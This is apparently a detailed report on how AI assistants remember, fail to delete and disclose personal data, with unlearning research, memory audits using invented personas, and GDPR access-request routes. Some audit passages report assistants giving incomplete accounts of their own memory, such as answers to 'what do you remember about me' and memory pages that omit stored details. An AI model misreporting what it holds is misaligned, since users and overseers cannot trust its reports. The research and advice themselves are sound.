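Targeted model editing tries to replace one fact. In a method called ROME, researchers first find a layer of the model that contributes strongly to a fact, such as where someone was born. That layer multiplies a list of numbers representing the person, k, by a matrix of weights, W. The result, v, helps to determine the answer. The editor calculates a small change, Δ, so that

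(W + Δ)k = v′

where v′ leads to the corrected answer, and results for other subjects change as little as possible.

An edit like this needs a correct answer to insert. There is one for a date of birth, but the right answer to "What disease does Ana have?" is that the assistant doesn't know. An edit can also fail when someone words the question differently, and it can disturb related facts. The Hamburg authority doubts that developers can adjust particular weights without risking the whole model. It cites an Anthropic demonstration in which strengthening one internal feature made a chatbot talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. That change was deliberately extreme, so it's weak evidence that a small, careful edit would disrupt the model.

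Machine unlearning tries to remove information without putting anything in its place. A simple version trains the model further to minimise

error on texts to keep − λ × error on texts to forget

where λ sets how strongly the model should forget. The model becomes worse at predicting the interview with Ana's father while staying good at everything else. But failing to repeat something isn't the same as no longer containing it.

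*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested unlearning methods by retraining models on some of the supposedly removed facts and then measuring their accuracy on the others. The facts were independent, so none could be inferred from another. For information from the original training, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so much of that information must still have been in the weights.

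Unlearned facts can also return without anyone trying to recover them. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits, which is called quantisation, to make the model cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that aim to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits. These methods change the weights so little that rounding can undo most of the change. A company that tested only the full-precision model could tell Ana in good faith that a fact was gone, then release a rounded version that still produced it.

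*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports a more durable approach. After unlearning, the researchers damaged the model's weights with random noise, then trained it to imitate the unlearned version's outputs. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the retrained model resisted relearning about as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation. The method is promising for removing a whole skill or subject, but it would take a lot of computation to answer one person's request. In July 2026, the EDPB still considered it difficult for companies to delete personal data from a trained model.

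Retraining from scratch without the relevant texts gives the strongest assurance that a memorised fact is gone. It is also the most expensive option, and the company first has to find every copy of those texts. If OpenAI can search reliably only for identifiers such as an email address, it could miss most of the pages about Ana's father. Companies are therefore more likely to promise to filter the next model's training data, as OpenAI promised the Dutch complainant, which leaves the current model unchanged until the company withdraws it.

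Even perfect retraining wouldn't solve Holmen's problem. No article about the invented murders existed, so there was nothing to remove from the training data, and a new model could generate a false claim about a different crime. Training the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks information about a person would probably help more with fabrications.

### What a company can truthfully disclose

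A company can't list everything its weights contain about Ana, but it can describe where the training data came from. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a company that can't inform people individually should publish its sources as precisely as possible. Good practice would include a searchable list of web addresses with the date or period of collection. If a complete list is impossible, the company should describe the types of source it left out and explain why. Ana could then check whether the newspaper's website was on the list, though she still wouldn't know whether the model had memorised the article. The guidelines were open for consultation until 30 October, and the law firm Baker McKenzie doesn't expect major changes to their structure.

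The company can also test what the model outputs about her by asking about her many times, in different words and languages, with memory, web search and output filters switched off. It would then repeat the questions on the finished product to see whether the filters work. The EDPB also expects developers that accidentally collect sensitive data to test whether people can extract it and to monitor outputs after release, as Reed Smith explains.

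A model that gives a clean result may still make the false claim. If it does so at a rate p, the chance of not seeing the claim in 100 independent answers is (1 − p)^100. That chance is about 5% when p is 3%, so 100 clean answers can't rule out a false claim in one of every 40 (2.5%). The result also applies only to the version and questions the company tested. The company should repeat the test after each update, including any quantisation, and delete the test answers afterwards so that they don't become a new file about Ana's health.

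The company should name the remedy it used, because "removed" could mean anything from a filter to a new model. The example below, with invented results, shows how it might answer Ana.

| Subject | Claim the company couldn't support | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Training sources | "We never trained on data about you." | "We found your full name on two pages in our training texts, listed here. Our search would miss pages that describe you without naming you." |
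| The model's answers | "The model contains nothing about you." | "We asked this version about you 100 times with memory, search and filters off. Three answers said that you have Parkinson's." |
| Remedy | "We have deleted your data from the model." | "We now block answers that state a private person's health. The weights haven't changed. We will leave both pages out when we train the next model." |

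## Testing whether what is shown matches what is held

Ana can read her memory page, but she can't see what it leaves out. Her own account is a poor place to look for gaps because, after a year of chats, she no longer remembers everything she has told the assistant. If it mentions that she dislikes ferries, she can't tell whether it stored an old comment or guessed correctly. An outsider can avoid both problems by opening a new account and posing as an invented person. The outsider then has a full list of what the assistant was told and can compare it with the page.

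### A test with an invented person

Suppose a tester invents a person named Ilse, who repairs church organs, has a rare blood disorder and owns a one-eyed ferret named Brisket. The details need to be unusual because assistants are good at guessing common ones. An assistant that had kept nothing about Ilse might still correctly guess that she is married and likes Italian food, but it wouldn't guess the ferret's name. Before starting, the tester writes down every detail and what would count as a correct answer.

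Ilse then talks to the assistant as an ordinary user would. She asks for help with a letter to her landlord about the ferret and mentions the blood disorder in a question about travel vaccinations. She never asks the assistant to remember anything, since the aim is to find out what it keeps unprompted. After the last chat, the tester copies the memory page word for word and notes the date, the subscription plan and the settings.

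Next, the tester deletes the chats but leaves memory on. Otherwise the assistant could find the ferret's name in an old conversation, which Ilse can already read in her chat history. If the assistant still gives the name after the chats are deleted, the company probably holds it somewhere else.

The questions should go from open to specific. "What do you remember about me?" comes first because a specific question can give information away. "What is my ferret called?" reveals that there is a ferret, so "Do you remember whether I have any pets?" is better. The tester asks each question several times, in separate chats, because answers vary. If a stored detail comes up in half of the answers, a tester who asks once will miss it half the time, but one who asks three times will miss it one time in eight.

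Finally, the tester deletes everything the settings allow, waits, and asks the same questions again.

A test can distort later results by creating new memories. When the assistant answers "Brisket", the name appears in a new chat, and the system may save it as a new memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats avoid this because they can draw on existing memories without adding any. In other systems, the tester has to delete the test chats before the next round. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents with memory, therefore measures separately whether an agent repeats deleted information and whether it writes that information back into memory.

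*AfterDeleteBench* also compares an agent that has seen a secret with one that hasn't. Ilse could do the same by opening a second account, sharing nothing about herself there, and asking it the same questions. If 27% of the answers from her own account were right after deletion and 6% from the second account (both figures are invented), about 21 percentage points would come from what she had said, and the other 6 from guesses the assistant could have made about anyone.

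### Five assistants and two invented people

FORGETMENOT, the November 2026 audit by Jarin and colleagues, applied most of this procedure to free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. The researchers also considered Grok and Mistral, but Grok's bot detection blocked their software and Mistral allowed only about 25 free messages a day.

The researchers invented two personas and gave each of them 83 attributes in 11 categories, from hobbies and diet to blood type, immigration status and drug use. A language model produced rare but plausible values, and the researchers used an older model, GPT-2, to check that the values were hard to predict. They generated about 13 realistic conversations per persona, each 10 to 14 turns long and some with typing mistakes. The details came up as the persona asked for help with emails, money or health. Browser software typed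 the persona's messages into each company's website.

The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, about 640 to supply the details and the rest to ask about them.

To measure storage, the researchers deleted the chats and left memory on. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared on the memory page, in the answer to an open question, or in the answer to a specific one such as "Do you remember my diet? If yes, tell me exactly." The table gives the results for ordinary conversation as counts out of 83 attributes, with percentages for the two main measures.

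| Assistant | Stored, by any measure | On the memory page | In answers to the open question | In answers to specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 (80.7%) | 33 (39.8%) | 26 | 59 |
| Replika | 49 (59.0%) | 32 (38.6%) | 35 | 40 |
| Copilot | 33 (39.8%) | None | 15 | 29 |
| Gemini | 28 (33.7%) | None | 14 | 25 |
| Claude | 26 (31.3%) | 21 (25.3%) | 5 | 21 |

Jarin and colleagues summarise the transparency gap as users seeing about 20% less than the assistants store. The figure is in percentage points of all 83 attributes, including those the assistant never stored, so it does not mean that users can see four-fifths of the stored data. ChatGPT's page covered 33 of 67 stored attributes (49%), so a user who trusted the page would have missed about half. Claude's page covered 81% of what the audit found, and Replika's covered 65%.

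The 20% figure also leaves out some of the attributes the researchers counted as stored. It comes from subtracting the attributes on the page from those in the answers to specific questions, which gives an average difference of 21.2 points. Subtracting the attributes on the page from all those stored gives 28.2 points. Claude's gap is zero by the narrower calculation because its page and its specific answers each revealed 21 attributes, though not all the same ones. Five of Claude's 26 stored attributes were missing from the page.

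Across all five assistants, the pages showed 86 of 203 stored attributes, or 42%. Excluding Copilot and Gemini, whose pages showed nothing, the figure is 61%.

Copilot's empty page is the most misleading result in the audit because the page does work in some cases. In a separate set of accounts, the personas pasted in documents containing words such as "remember", and Copilot's page listed about 40% of the attributes, though it still omitted others that Copilot had stored. Someone who tested the page by typing "remember that I'm vegetarian" would therefore probably see the entry appear and conclude that the page was reliable, even though it would still omit the details Copilot had picked up from ordinary conversation.

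Asking the assistant cannot replace a complete page. OpenAI tells users they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, but in the audit that question revealed only 26 of the 67 stored attributes, fewer than the page did. Claude's answer contained five attributes, while its page had 21. Users could find most of the rest only if they already knew what to ask about.

### What deletion removed

For the last round, the researchers deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and asked the specific questions again. The table shows the share of answers with the right detail for accounts used for ordinary conversations. The "before" answers also came after the chats were deleted, so the difference should reflect the deletion of saved memories.

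| Assistant | Before deleting saved memories | After deleting them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 24% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 4% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 49% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 94% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0% | 100% |

These percentages are lower than the storage figures because they are based on individual answers, whereas an attribute counted as stored if it came up even once. ChatGPT revealed 59 of the 83 attributes when asked specific questions, but only 35% of its answers were right, so a tester who asked each question once would have missed many of those attributes.

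After deletion, ChatGPT's answers still included a persona's bowel disease, work visa and drug use. Copilot's answers barely changed, even though Microsoft tells users they can delete specific memories or all of them. For Claude and Gemini, deletion seems to have worked after ordinary conversation. It was less complete in accounts that had received pasted documents, where Claude still gave the right detail in 5.0% of answers and Gemini in 7.9%.

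A correct answer 48 hours after deletion doesn't mean that the company has kept the data for good, because deletion may take longer than that. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems and allows itself up to 30 days for some of them. Google says it aims to remove deleted activity from view immediately and then begins deleting it from storage.

Gemini's results suggest that this delay may matter. The researchers couldn't find the control that Google's instructions describe for deleting all of Gemini's memories, so they used the steps for deleting chats instead. They had apparently followed the same steps before the earlier round, when 10.3% of answers were right. The paper mentions the 48-hour wait only for the last round, when no answers were right. If the wait explains the difference, some of the 28 attributes that the audit counted as stored in Gemini may have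 come from chats that Google hadn't finished deleting.

A tester could settle this by asking again after a week and after 35 days. If the system has stopped giving the right answers by then, deletion is slow, and the company should tell users how long it takes. If it still gives them, the data remains in a store that none of the user's controls cleared. Either result matters to someone like Ana, who might delete a health entry on Friday because a colleague will borrow her laptop on Monday.

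### How much weight the audit can bear

The audit's main weakness is that it used only two invented people, so even thousands of questions could not show how much accounts differ. Copilot's results suggest that they may differ greatly. After deletion, 23.8% of its answers were right in the accounts with ordinary conversations but only 1.9% in those with pasted documents. There is no obvious reason why deletion should work so much better on pasted text. It may have failed in some accounts or during some weeks, which a test with twenty personas would show.

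The conversations also contained unusually many personal details, about six each on average. When people mention such details less often, an assistant might keep a smaller share of them, or a larger share because each one stands out more.

An AI model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each answer contained the right detail. Relying on an AI judge seems to be a minor problem, because two people independently labelled 500 answers and agreed closely, and GPT-4.1 matched their final labels 99% of the time. An error rate of 1% hardly affects ChatGPT's 26.7%, but is larger than Claude's 0.6%. With 83 attributes, two personas and three repetitions, there were probably about 500 specific questions, so Claude's figure would represent about three answers, which a person could read to decide whether Claude had revealed anything.

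Jarin and colleagues relied on rare values to make lucky guesses unlikely. This works well for a surname or an illness, but lucky guesses are harder to rule out for attributes with only a few possible values, such as gender or marital status. An untrained account would have shown how often each assistant guessed these correctly.

The products also changed during the study. ChatGPT's running summary began to replace the older list in June 2026, and OpenAI planned to extend it to free users over the following weeks. The researchers deleted ChatGPT's memories with a control for the list, so the 33 visible attributes were probably those shown in the list. OpenAI says the new summary shows the highlights, so it may well show less. Anthropic's statement that users can see everything Claude remembers dates from August, after the audit had ended, so the five missing attributes don't disprove it,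 but they are a good reason to test it.

Finally, the personas disclosed information only about themselves, so the audit couldn't detect a mistake like the one in Ana's account, where the system recorded her father's illness as hers. It also didn't test what the assistants store about relatives and colleagues. A tester could cover both by giving Ilse a brother with sleep apnoea, asking several questions about his treatment, and later asking the assistant about Ilse's own health.

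### What questions can't find

If an assistant gives a correct and unusual detail, the information is almost certainly still stored somewhere. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because the assistant may have failed to find it. In ChatGPT's results, for example, specific questions revealed 59 attributes, but another eight appeared only on the memory page or in answers to the open question.

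*Causal Memory Policy* (2026) measured the same problem on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. The system it tested never retrieved 54% of the memories it needed for its answers. A memory page might list such an entry even though the entry affects no answer. If the page also omitted the entry, neither the page nor the questions would reveal it. The audit's storage figures are therefore minimums, apart from lucky guesses and chats awaiting deletion.

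Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, studied memory systems that they ran themselves, so they could check what remained after a deletion. They planted 456 secrets in long invented conversations about work, family and friends. Then they deleted each message that stated a secret, along with everything the system had derived from that message. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about each secret twice, once when it had to find the relevant records through the system's own search and once when they gave it all the surviving records relevant to the secret.

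The difference was large. In a system that retrieves whole past sessions, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the assistant answered 24.3% of the questions correctly by searching and 98.7% when it received the records. The share of recoverable secrets that a question-based test would miss is then roughly

(98.7 − 24.3) / 98.7 ≈ 75%

None of the surviving records stated the secret, but several together implied it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a note about a dinner might name the owner's spouse. The researchers made sure every secret could be inferred this way, so most facts in a real account will be harder to reconstruct. Illness may be an exception. If Ana deleted "Ana's father has Parkinson's disease" but the assistant still had notes about his neurologist, his tremor and the times he takes levodopa, a common Parkinson's drug,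 almost any model could work out the diagnosis.

Deleting more records helped, but many secrets could still be recovered. After a model chose ten more messages to delete from 20 suggested by the system's search, the remaining records still revealed 39% to 76% of the secrets, depending on the system and model. The search had often missed the messages that gave the secrets away.

Questioning an assistant can't reveal every stored copy of a person's data. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) examined the code of mem0, a memory component for AI agents, and found that version 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Deleted data can also remain in unused parts of a database, in search indexes and in backups. The assistant may never read these copies. If so, they wouldn't affect its answers, but the company would still hold the data. Only the company, or a regulator with access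 to its systems, can check for them.

An outsider can therefore test for what Jarin and colleagues call functional deletion, meaning that the assistant no longer retrieves or uses the information. They recommend that the law require it. Functional deletion would be enough for Ana's walking routes, but it wouldn't protect her if someone stole a backup or a court ordered the company to hand over its records.

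The company itself could apply a stricter test by comparing the memory after a deletion with a memory that never held the information. Ramesh (2026) did this with Gemma 3, an open-weight model, in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*. The model revealed fewer deleted answers when an exchange's own entries were removed from memory than when it was told to forget them. But a purpose-built attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, probably because the exchange had already influenced later entries, much as Ana's false diagnosis led to the entry about limited mobility.

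### What real accounts contained

Tests with invented people can show what an assistant does with known facts, but not what it has kept about its actual users. To study that, researchers have relied on exports, the copies of their own data that people can request from a company. The most careful of these studies is Dash and colleagues' analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT entries. Its 80 donors had each held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and nearly all of them lived in Europe or the United States.

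The study's best-known figure is that 96% of entries had no detected request. The keyword search behind that figure used only English words, although 30 of the 65 people with entries mainly used other languages. It would have missed a request from an Italian who typed "ricordati" ("remember").

Later work suggests that this made little difference. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* covers 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and still found none for more than 95% of entries.

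Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the entries are grounded in what users said. This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, so a false entry can score highly. If Ana had once written "my father has Parkinson's disease", the false entry "Ana has Parkinson's disease" would score at least 75%, because three of its four words match. It would score 100% if she had also typed her own name somewhere.

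The history in this comparison also includes entries that ChatGPT had written earlier. When the researchers compared each entry only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap fell to 63%. A better guide to accuracy is the share of entries that GPT-4o rated as directly stated or paraphrased, which was 77%.

GPT-4o also classified 52% of the entries as psychological, meaning they described someone's wishes, intentions, feelings, beliefs or other mental states. Almost everyone with saved entries had at least one of these. The psychological category is broad because it counts preferences as wishes, and wishes appear in 73% of these entries. Emotions appear in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. One recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. Such entries may be more intimate than much of what the GDPR protects as special-category data, but they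 often fall outside that category.

The results for sensitive data conflict with the policy OpenAI announced in 2024 of steering ChatGPT away from remembering such details unless users ask. In September 2026, OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, about an annual review feature, still described ChatGPT as "trained not to proactively remember sensitive information", but its main help page on memory now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

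GPT-4o labelled 28% of entries as personal data and 7% as special-category data, and these labels are the weakest part of the study. On a sample of 100 English entries, the two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time. Mislabelling is still unlikely to explain the conflict with the policy, because even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive topics, more than a third of the special-category labels would have to be wrong for users to have requested every sensitive entry.

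The FORGETMENOT audit supports this conclusion using a different method. In ordinary conversation, its personas never asked ChatGPT to remember anything, but ChatGPT stored 91% of their health attributes. Some of these attributes may have come from chats that OpenAI hadn't finished deleting, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them did.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* also found Ana's kind of error in real accounts, where ChatGPT's memory tended to record temporary symptoms as lasting diagnoses. Another language model did the labelling, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a memory feature that looks for durable facts could easily make this mistake.

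In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined a larger set of 12,112 saved memories from 766 people, using GPT-5 to label them. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to save them. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, so most people who open their memory page will probably find it mundane.

The exceptions are more worrying. Garimella found 84 highly sensitive memories, or 0.7%, belonging to 46 people. One memory contained the username and password for a student's database, and others listed the names and doses of psychiatric drugs. More than a quarter of the users, 205 people, had memories with identifying information about someone else, such as a child's name and age or an ex-partner's behaviour.

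Garimella presents this as a first pass that took a few hours with AI coding tools, cost less than $10 and may contain errors. Garimella reports no figure for how often human readers agreed with the labels, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than those of Dash and colleagues. But a password in a memory entry is easy to recognise, and one example is enough to show that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail.

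The larger number of users also adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Garimella and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* each started with about 1,200 donated histories, many from India, Brazil and Pakistan, so the two samples may include many of the same people.

All three studies read saved entries, which the export records as ChatGPT writes them, so they reveal little about the running summary that has since become the default. An export alone also can't show whether it omits an entry that appears on the user's page. Planted details can help, because a tester can look for one, such as Ilse's ferret, on the page, in the assistant's answers and in the exported file.

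### An audit checklist

A tester can complete the list below with two accounts, one for the invented person and one as a control that is given none of the details. One person could do this by hand for a single product, but a fair comparison between products needs many more invented people. Comparing answers with and without a single entry is a separate test, because it measures how much the entry changes the answers, not whether the company holds it.

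| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Mention a health condition without asking the assistant to remember it, then check the page and ask about it | The system keeps sensitive data that the company says it avoids |
| Delete the chats, then ask about each detail that is missing from the page | The company holds information that the page doesn't show |
| Compare the answer to "What do you remember about me?" with the page | The assistant's account of its own memory is incomplete |
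| Ask about a relative's illness, then ask what the assistant knows about the user's health | The system records facts about the wrong person |
| Put the same questions to the control account | The tester has mistaken guesses for memories |
| Delete everything and ask again after two days | Deleted information still reaches answers |
| Ask once more after 35 days | Deletion has failed and isn't merely slow |
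| Delete one fact, keep related details, and ask a question that requires the fact | The assistant can work out what the user deleted |
| Repeat the tests after a major update | Earlier results no longer describe the product |

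## Making an access request and challenging an incomplete answer

Outside tests can show that an assistant retains more about Ana than its memory page displays, but only the company can search its databases and logs. An access request is a person's legal demand for a copy of the data held about them and information on how it is used, and it obliges the company to search. A poor answer also gives Ana something specific to complain about.

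### Starting with the export

Ana can download some of her data without writing to anyone, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer an export. OpenAI's export contains mostly the user's conversations, with some account details. It also shows each saved entry inside the conversation where ChatGPT wrote it.

This is useful evidence for Ana because the false diagnosis would appear beside her question about exercises. But the file doesn't show whether the entry is still in use. A profile that a background process compiles after the chats have ended doesn't belong to any one conversation, so it may not be in the file.

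The EDPB's guidelines on the right of access let companies use self-service tools, as long as the tool doesn't limit what people receive. If the tool's export leaves out personal data, the company has to supply that data some other way. Ana should download the export first, then ask for whatever is missing.

### What to ask for

| Place | What Ana should request | A sign that something is missing |
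|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | The exact text of every entry, with dates and sources, including deleted entries the company still holds | An entry she has seen on the page isn't in the answer |
| Derived profile | The full text that the software copies into the model's input, and any earlier versions | She receives only the summary from her settings page |
| Past chats | All chats, including archived ones and copies kept for human review | Gaps in the dates |
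| Connected files and email | What the assistant retrieved, and anything it derived from that | A list of connected apps without any content |
| Activity logs | When and why software or staff used her data, plus any advertising topics or safety labels | Sign-in times and nothing else |
| Model weights | Whether the company trained on her chats, and for which models | A general remark about improving services |

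Two judgments from 2023 strengthen such a request. In a case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice held that a company normally has to name the recipients of someone's data if the person asks, rather than just list categories. In the other, a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his records. The judges decided that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those searches, though not normally to the employees' names. Ana could rely on the second judgment to learn when reviewers opened her chats. It's less certain that the judgment also covers each time the software copied her entry into the model's input, but the argument seems reasonable.

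Her request could be as short as this:

1. Please send me a copy of all the personal data you hold about me, including anything your systems inferred.
2. Please include the full text of every saved entry, summary or profile that you use to personalise answers.
3. Which chat, file or other source did each item come from, when did you write it, and did I state it or did you infer it?
4. When and for what purposes have you used the entry "Ana has Parkinson's disease"?
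5. Which organisations have received it?
6. How long do you keep each kind of data, including logs?
7. Have you used my chats to train a model, and if so, which one?
8. If you are withholding anything, what kind of data is it and what is your legal reason?

Ana would do better to ask for deletion in a second letter. If the company deletes the entry before answering her access request, she may never learn where it came from or who received it.

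When the answer arrives, Ana can check it against what the assistant has revealed. If the assistant once said it chose a flat route because of her health, but the answer has no health entry, she can quote that reply and its date and ask the company to search again. She can also print the summary in the model's input, as Willison did, and check that the answer includes it. A long list of only her own statements would suggest that the inferences are stored somewhere else.

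### Identity checks and deadlines

An identity check protects Ana, because a year of her chats would be valuable to a stranger. In 2019 James Pavur and Casey Knerr sent access requests to about 150 organisations in the name of Pavur's fiancée, who had agreed to the experiment. Of the 83 that held data about her, around a quarter handed it over without verifying who was asking.

Under the GDPR, a company may ask for more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. If Ana sends the request while signed in to her account, the company should rarely need a scan of her passport.

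The company then has a month to answer, so if it receives Ana's request on 8 December 2026, it must answer by 8 January 2027. If the request is complex or she has made several, it can take two more months, until 8 March, but it must tell her about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. In the UK, the time limit also pauses while the company waits for her to clarify an unclear request, as Judge-Raza and Parsons explain in *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests* (2026). California allows 45 days, which a business can extend once by another 45.

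### How well access requests work

In the largest official review, which the EDPB coordinated in 2024, 32 European data protection authorities examined how organisations handle access requests. They received responses from 1,185 organisations, ranging from small firms to public bodies. Two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average to high. The authorities also found some organisations without a documented procedure for requests, and others that put up barriers such as excessive demands for identification.

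Researchers who sent requests themselves had worse experiences. Jacob Kröger and colleagues wrote to the makers of 225 mobile apps in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% couldn't be reached or never replied, and only 15% to 53% fulfilled the request. The success rate fell between the GDPR's start in 2018 and the final round. Jef Ausloos and Pierre Dewitte contacted about 60 online services in 2017, before the GDPR applied, and concluded that most did not handle access adequately.

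The methods probably explain much of this difference. An organisation answering a regulator has a reason to present its procedures favourably, while an app maker emailed by an apparently ordinary customer doesn't know anyone is checking. The app makers also included many small firms, and the authorities found that large organisations, and those with many requests, tended to do better. OpenAI or Google would therefore probably answer Ana on time. It is less clear that they would answer completely, because none of these researchers had a full list of what each organisation held.

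No comparable test of AI assistants seems to have been published. Jarin and colleagues compared memory pages with answers, but they didn't send access requests. The nearest evidence comes from individual disputes. In noyb's first complaint about ChatGPT, for example, noyb considered OpenAI's reply to an access request incomplete.

A group of volunteers could test whether answers to access requests are complete, which the earlier studies couldn't do. They would plant a few harmless, unusual details in their own accounts, keep a list, and check which ones came back. The volunteers would have to use their own accounts because only real people have rights under the GDPR, so a tester couldn't simply send a request for Ilse, the invented organ repairer.

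### The Uber and Ola drivers

An access request can be worth pursuing even when the first answer is poor. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information on how the company's systems affected matching, pricing and ratings. Other drivers brought a similar case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers and ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

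The disputed data included records that the drivers hadn't supplied and couldn't see, such as the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles that Ola assigned to them. Like the entry about Ana, these were a company's conclusions about a person, and the drivers couldn't challenge them without learning what they were.

In a related case, four Uber drivers contested the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the decisions. The judges found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

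The drivers didn't get the information immediately after winning. In October 2023 another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it still hadn't properly explained the decisions to two drivers. The drivers had more at stake than Ana has with her walking routes, and a union and a data rights organisation supported them. Few people would go that far over a line in an assistant's memory. But if a travel insurer had refused Ana because of the false diagnosis, she could use the assistant's records to find out why, and then take the insurer's decision to a human reviewer or a court.

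### Routes after a poor answer

Ana should first write back to the company and say what is missing. A specific statement such as "You sent no derived profile, but your help page describes one" is easier to act on than a complaint that the answer seems short. It also gives a regulator a clear question to investigate.

If that fails, she can complain for free to the data protection authority where she lives. It may pass the case to the authority in the country where the company has its European headquarters, which for OpenAI is Ireland. Within three months, the authority has to tell her the outcome or, if it hasn't decided yet, how the complaint is progressing. She can go to court if it doesn't. Both noyb complaints about ChatGPT went to Ireland and were still pending at noyb's last update.

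The situation in Britain may be no better. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints, compared its new way of sorting them to a "digital bin", and threatened legal action.

Ana can also sue the company without waiting for a regulator. A court can order disclosure and impose daily penalties until the company complies, as the Uber drivers' case shows. She can claim compensation too if she proves that the breach caused her some harm, which may include distress. For most people the main obstacle is the cost of a lawyer.

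A representative body can take over much of this work. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf, and some countries let such bodies act without a named person. noyb is one such body, and the German consumer federation vzbv won its case against Snap over My AI. An organisation can also collect similar answers from many users. If a hundred people all received exports without a derived profile, a regulator would find it hard to treat the omission as a single clerical error.

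In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about their control over their data. In 2023 the US government, acting for the FTC, accused Amazon of telling users of its voice assistant, Alexa, that they could delete their voice recordings and location data, when Amazon kept some of that data. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle these charges and others about children's data.

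The same approach could apply to an AI company that promises users they can see everything an assistant remembers. Investigators would need to show that the promise was misleading and mattered to users. Tests with invented people could supply some of the evidence. Ana could report a company to the FTC, but she couldn't sue under that law herself, and a settlement might not get her a copy of her profile.

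### What regulators have done about AI assistants

Italy's data protection authority acted first, temporarily stopping OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, partly because the company hadn't properly told people what it collected. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy about four weeks later, after publishing more information and adding a form for objecting to training. The authority later fined OpenAI and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled that decision, so the suspension has had more visible effect than the investigation that followed it.

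The same authority blocked Replika in February 2023 and fined Luka, the companion app's maker, €5 million in 2025. Its reasons included an inadequate privacy notice, the lack of a proper legal basis and missing age checks. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind the app. A company can improve its privacy notice without completing its memory page, and Replika's page still had gaps when Jarin and colleagues tested it.

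On 8 October 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had made or promised changes after it examined how they handle personal data. According to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), the developers committed to explain more clearly how they train models on personal information and to give people better ways to exercise their rights. The ICO plans to check that they keep these promises. Persuasion of this kind reaches more companies at once than a fine does and leaves no decision for a court to annul, but a promise of "better ways" is hard to enforce until someone specifies what an answer to a request has to contain.

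### Requests written with AI

Ana might well ask an AI assistant to draft her request, as many people now do. The law firm Ropes & Gray attributes part of a sustained rise in requests to AI, which can produce long, detailed demands in seconds.

Under the ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence*, published on 11 November 2026, organisations have to treat an AI-generated request like any other. Ana doesn't need to cite the right article. Her request would be valid even if the assistant had invented a court case or quoted a law from another country, as long as it was clear that she wanted her personal information.

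A company also can't take extra time just because the text is long or repetitive. Judge-Raza and Parsons point out that it needs a real difficulty in finding, reviewing or disclosing the data. It shouldn't ask for clarification just to pressure someone into asking for less. Metadata such as file access times can be personal data, which should help Ana when she asks for logs, though the company doesn't have to search every technical log.

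An organisation needs objective evidence to refuse a request or charge for it, such as a pattern of repeated requests or an intention to harass. The ICO's *When can we consider a SAR to be manifestly unfounded or excessive?* adds that the organisation should be able to explain its justification to the requester and, if necessary, to the regulator.

AI drafting creates some new risks. An assistant may insert a false correspondence address, and a careless company could then send Ana's chats to a stranger. Fraudsters can also use AI to forge identity documents or a letter of authority. In both cases, the ICO advises checking with the person directly. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, suggests phoning the requester when requests for clarification produce only further broad, AI-written text.

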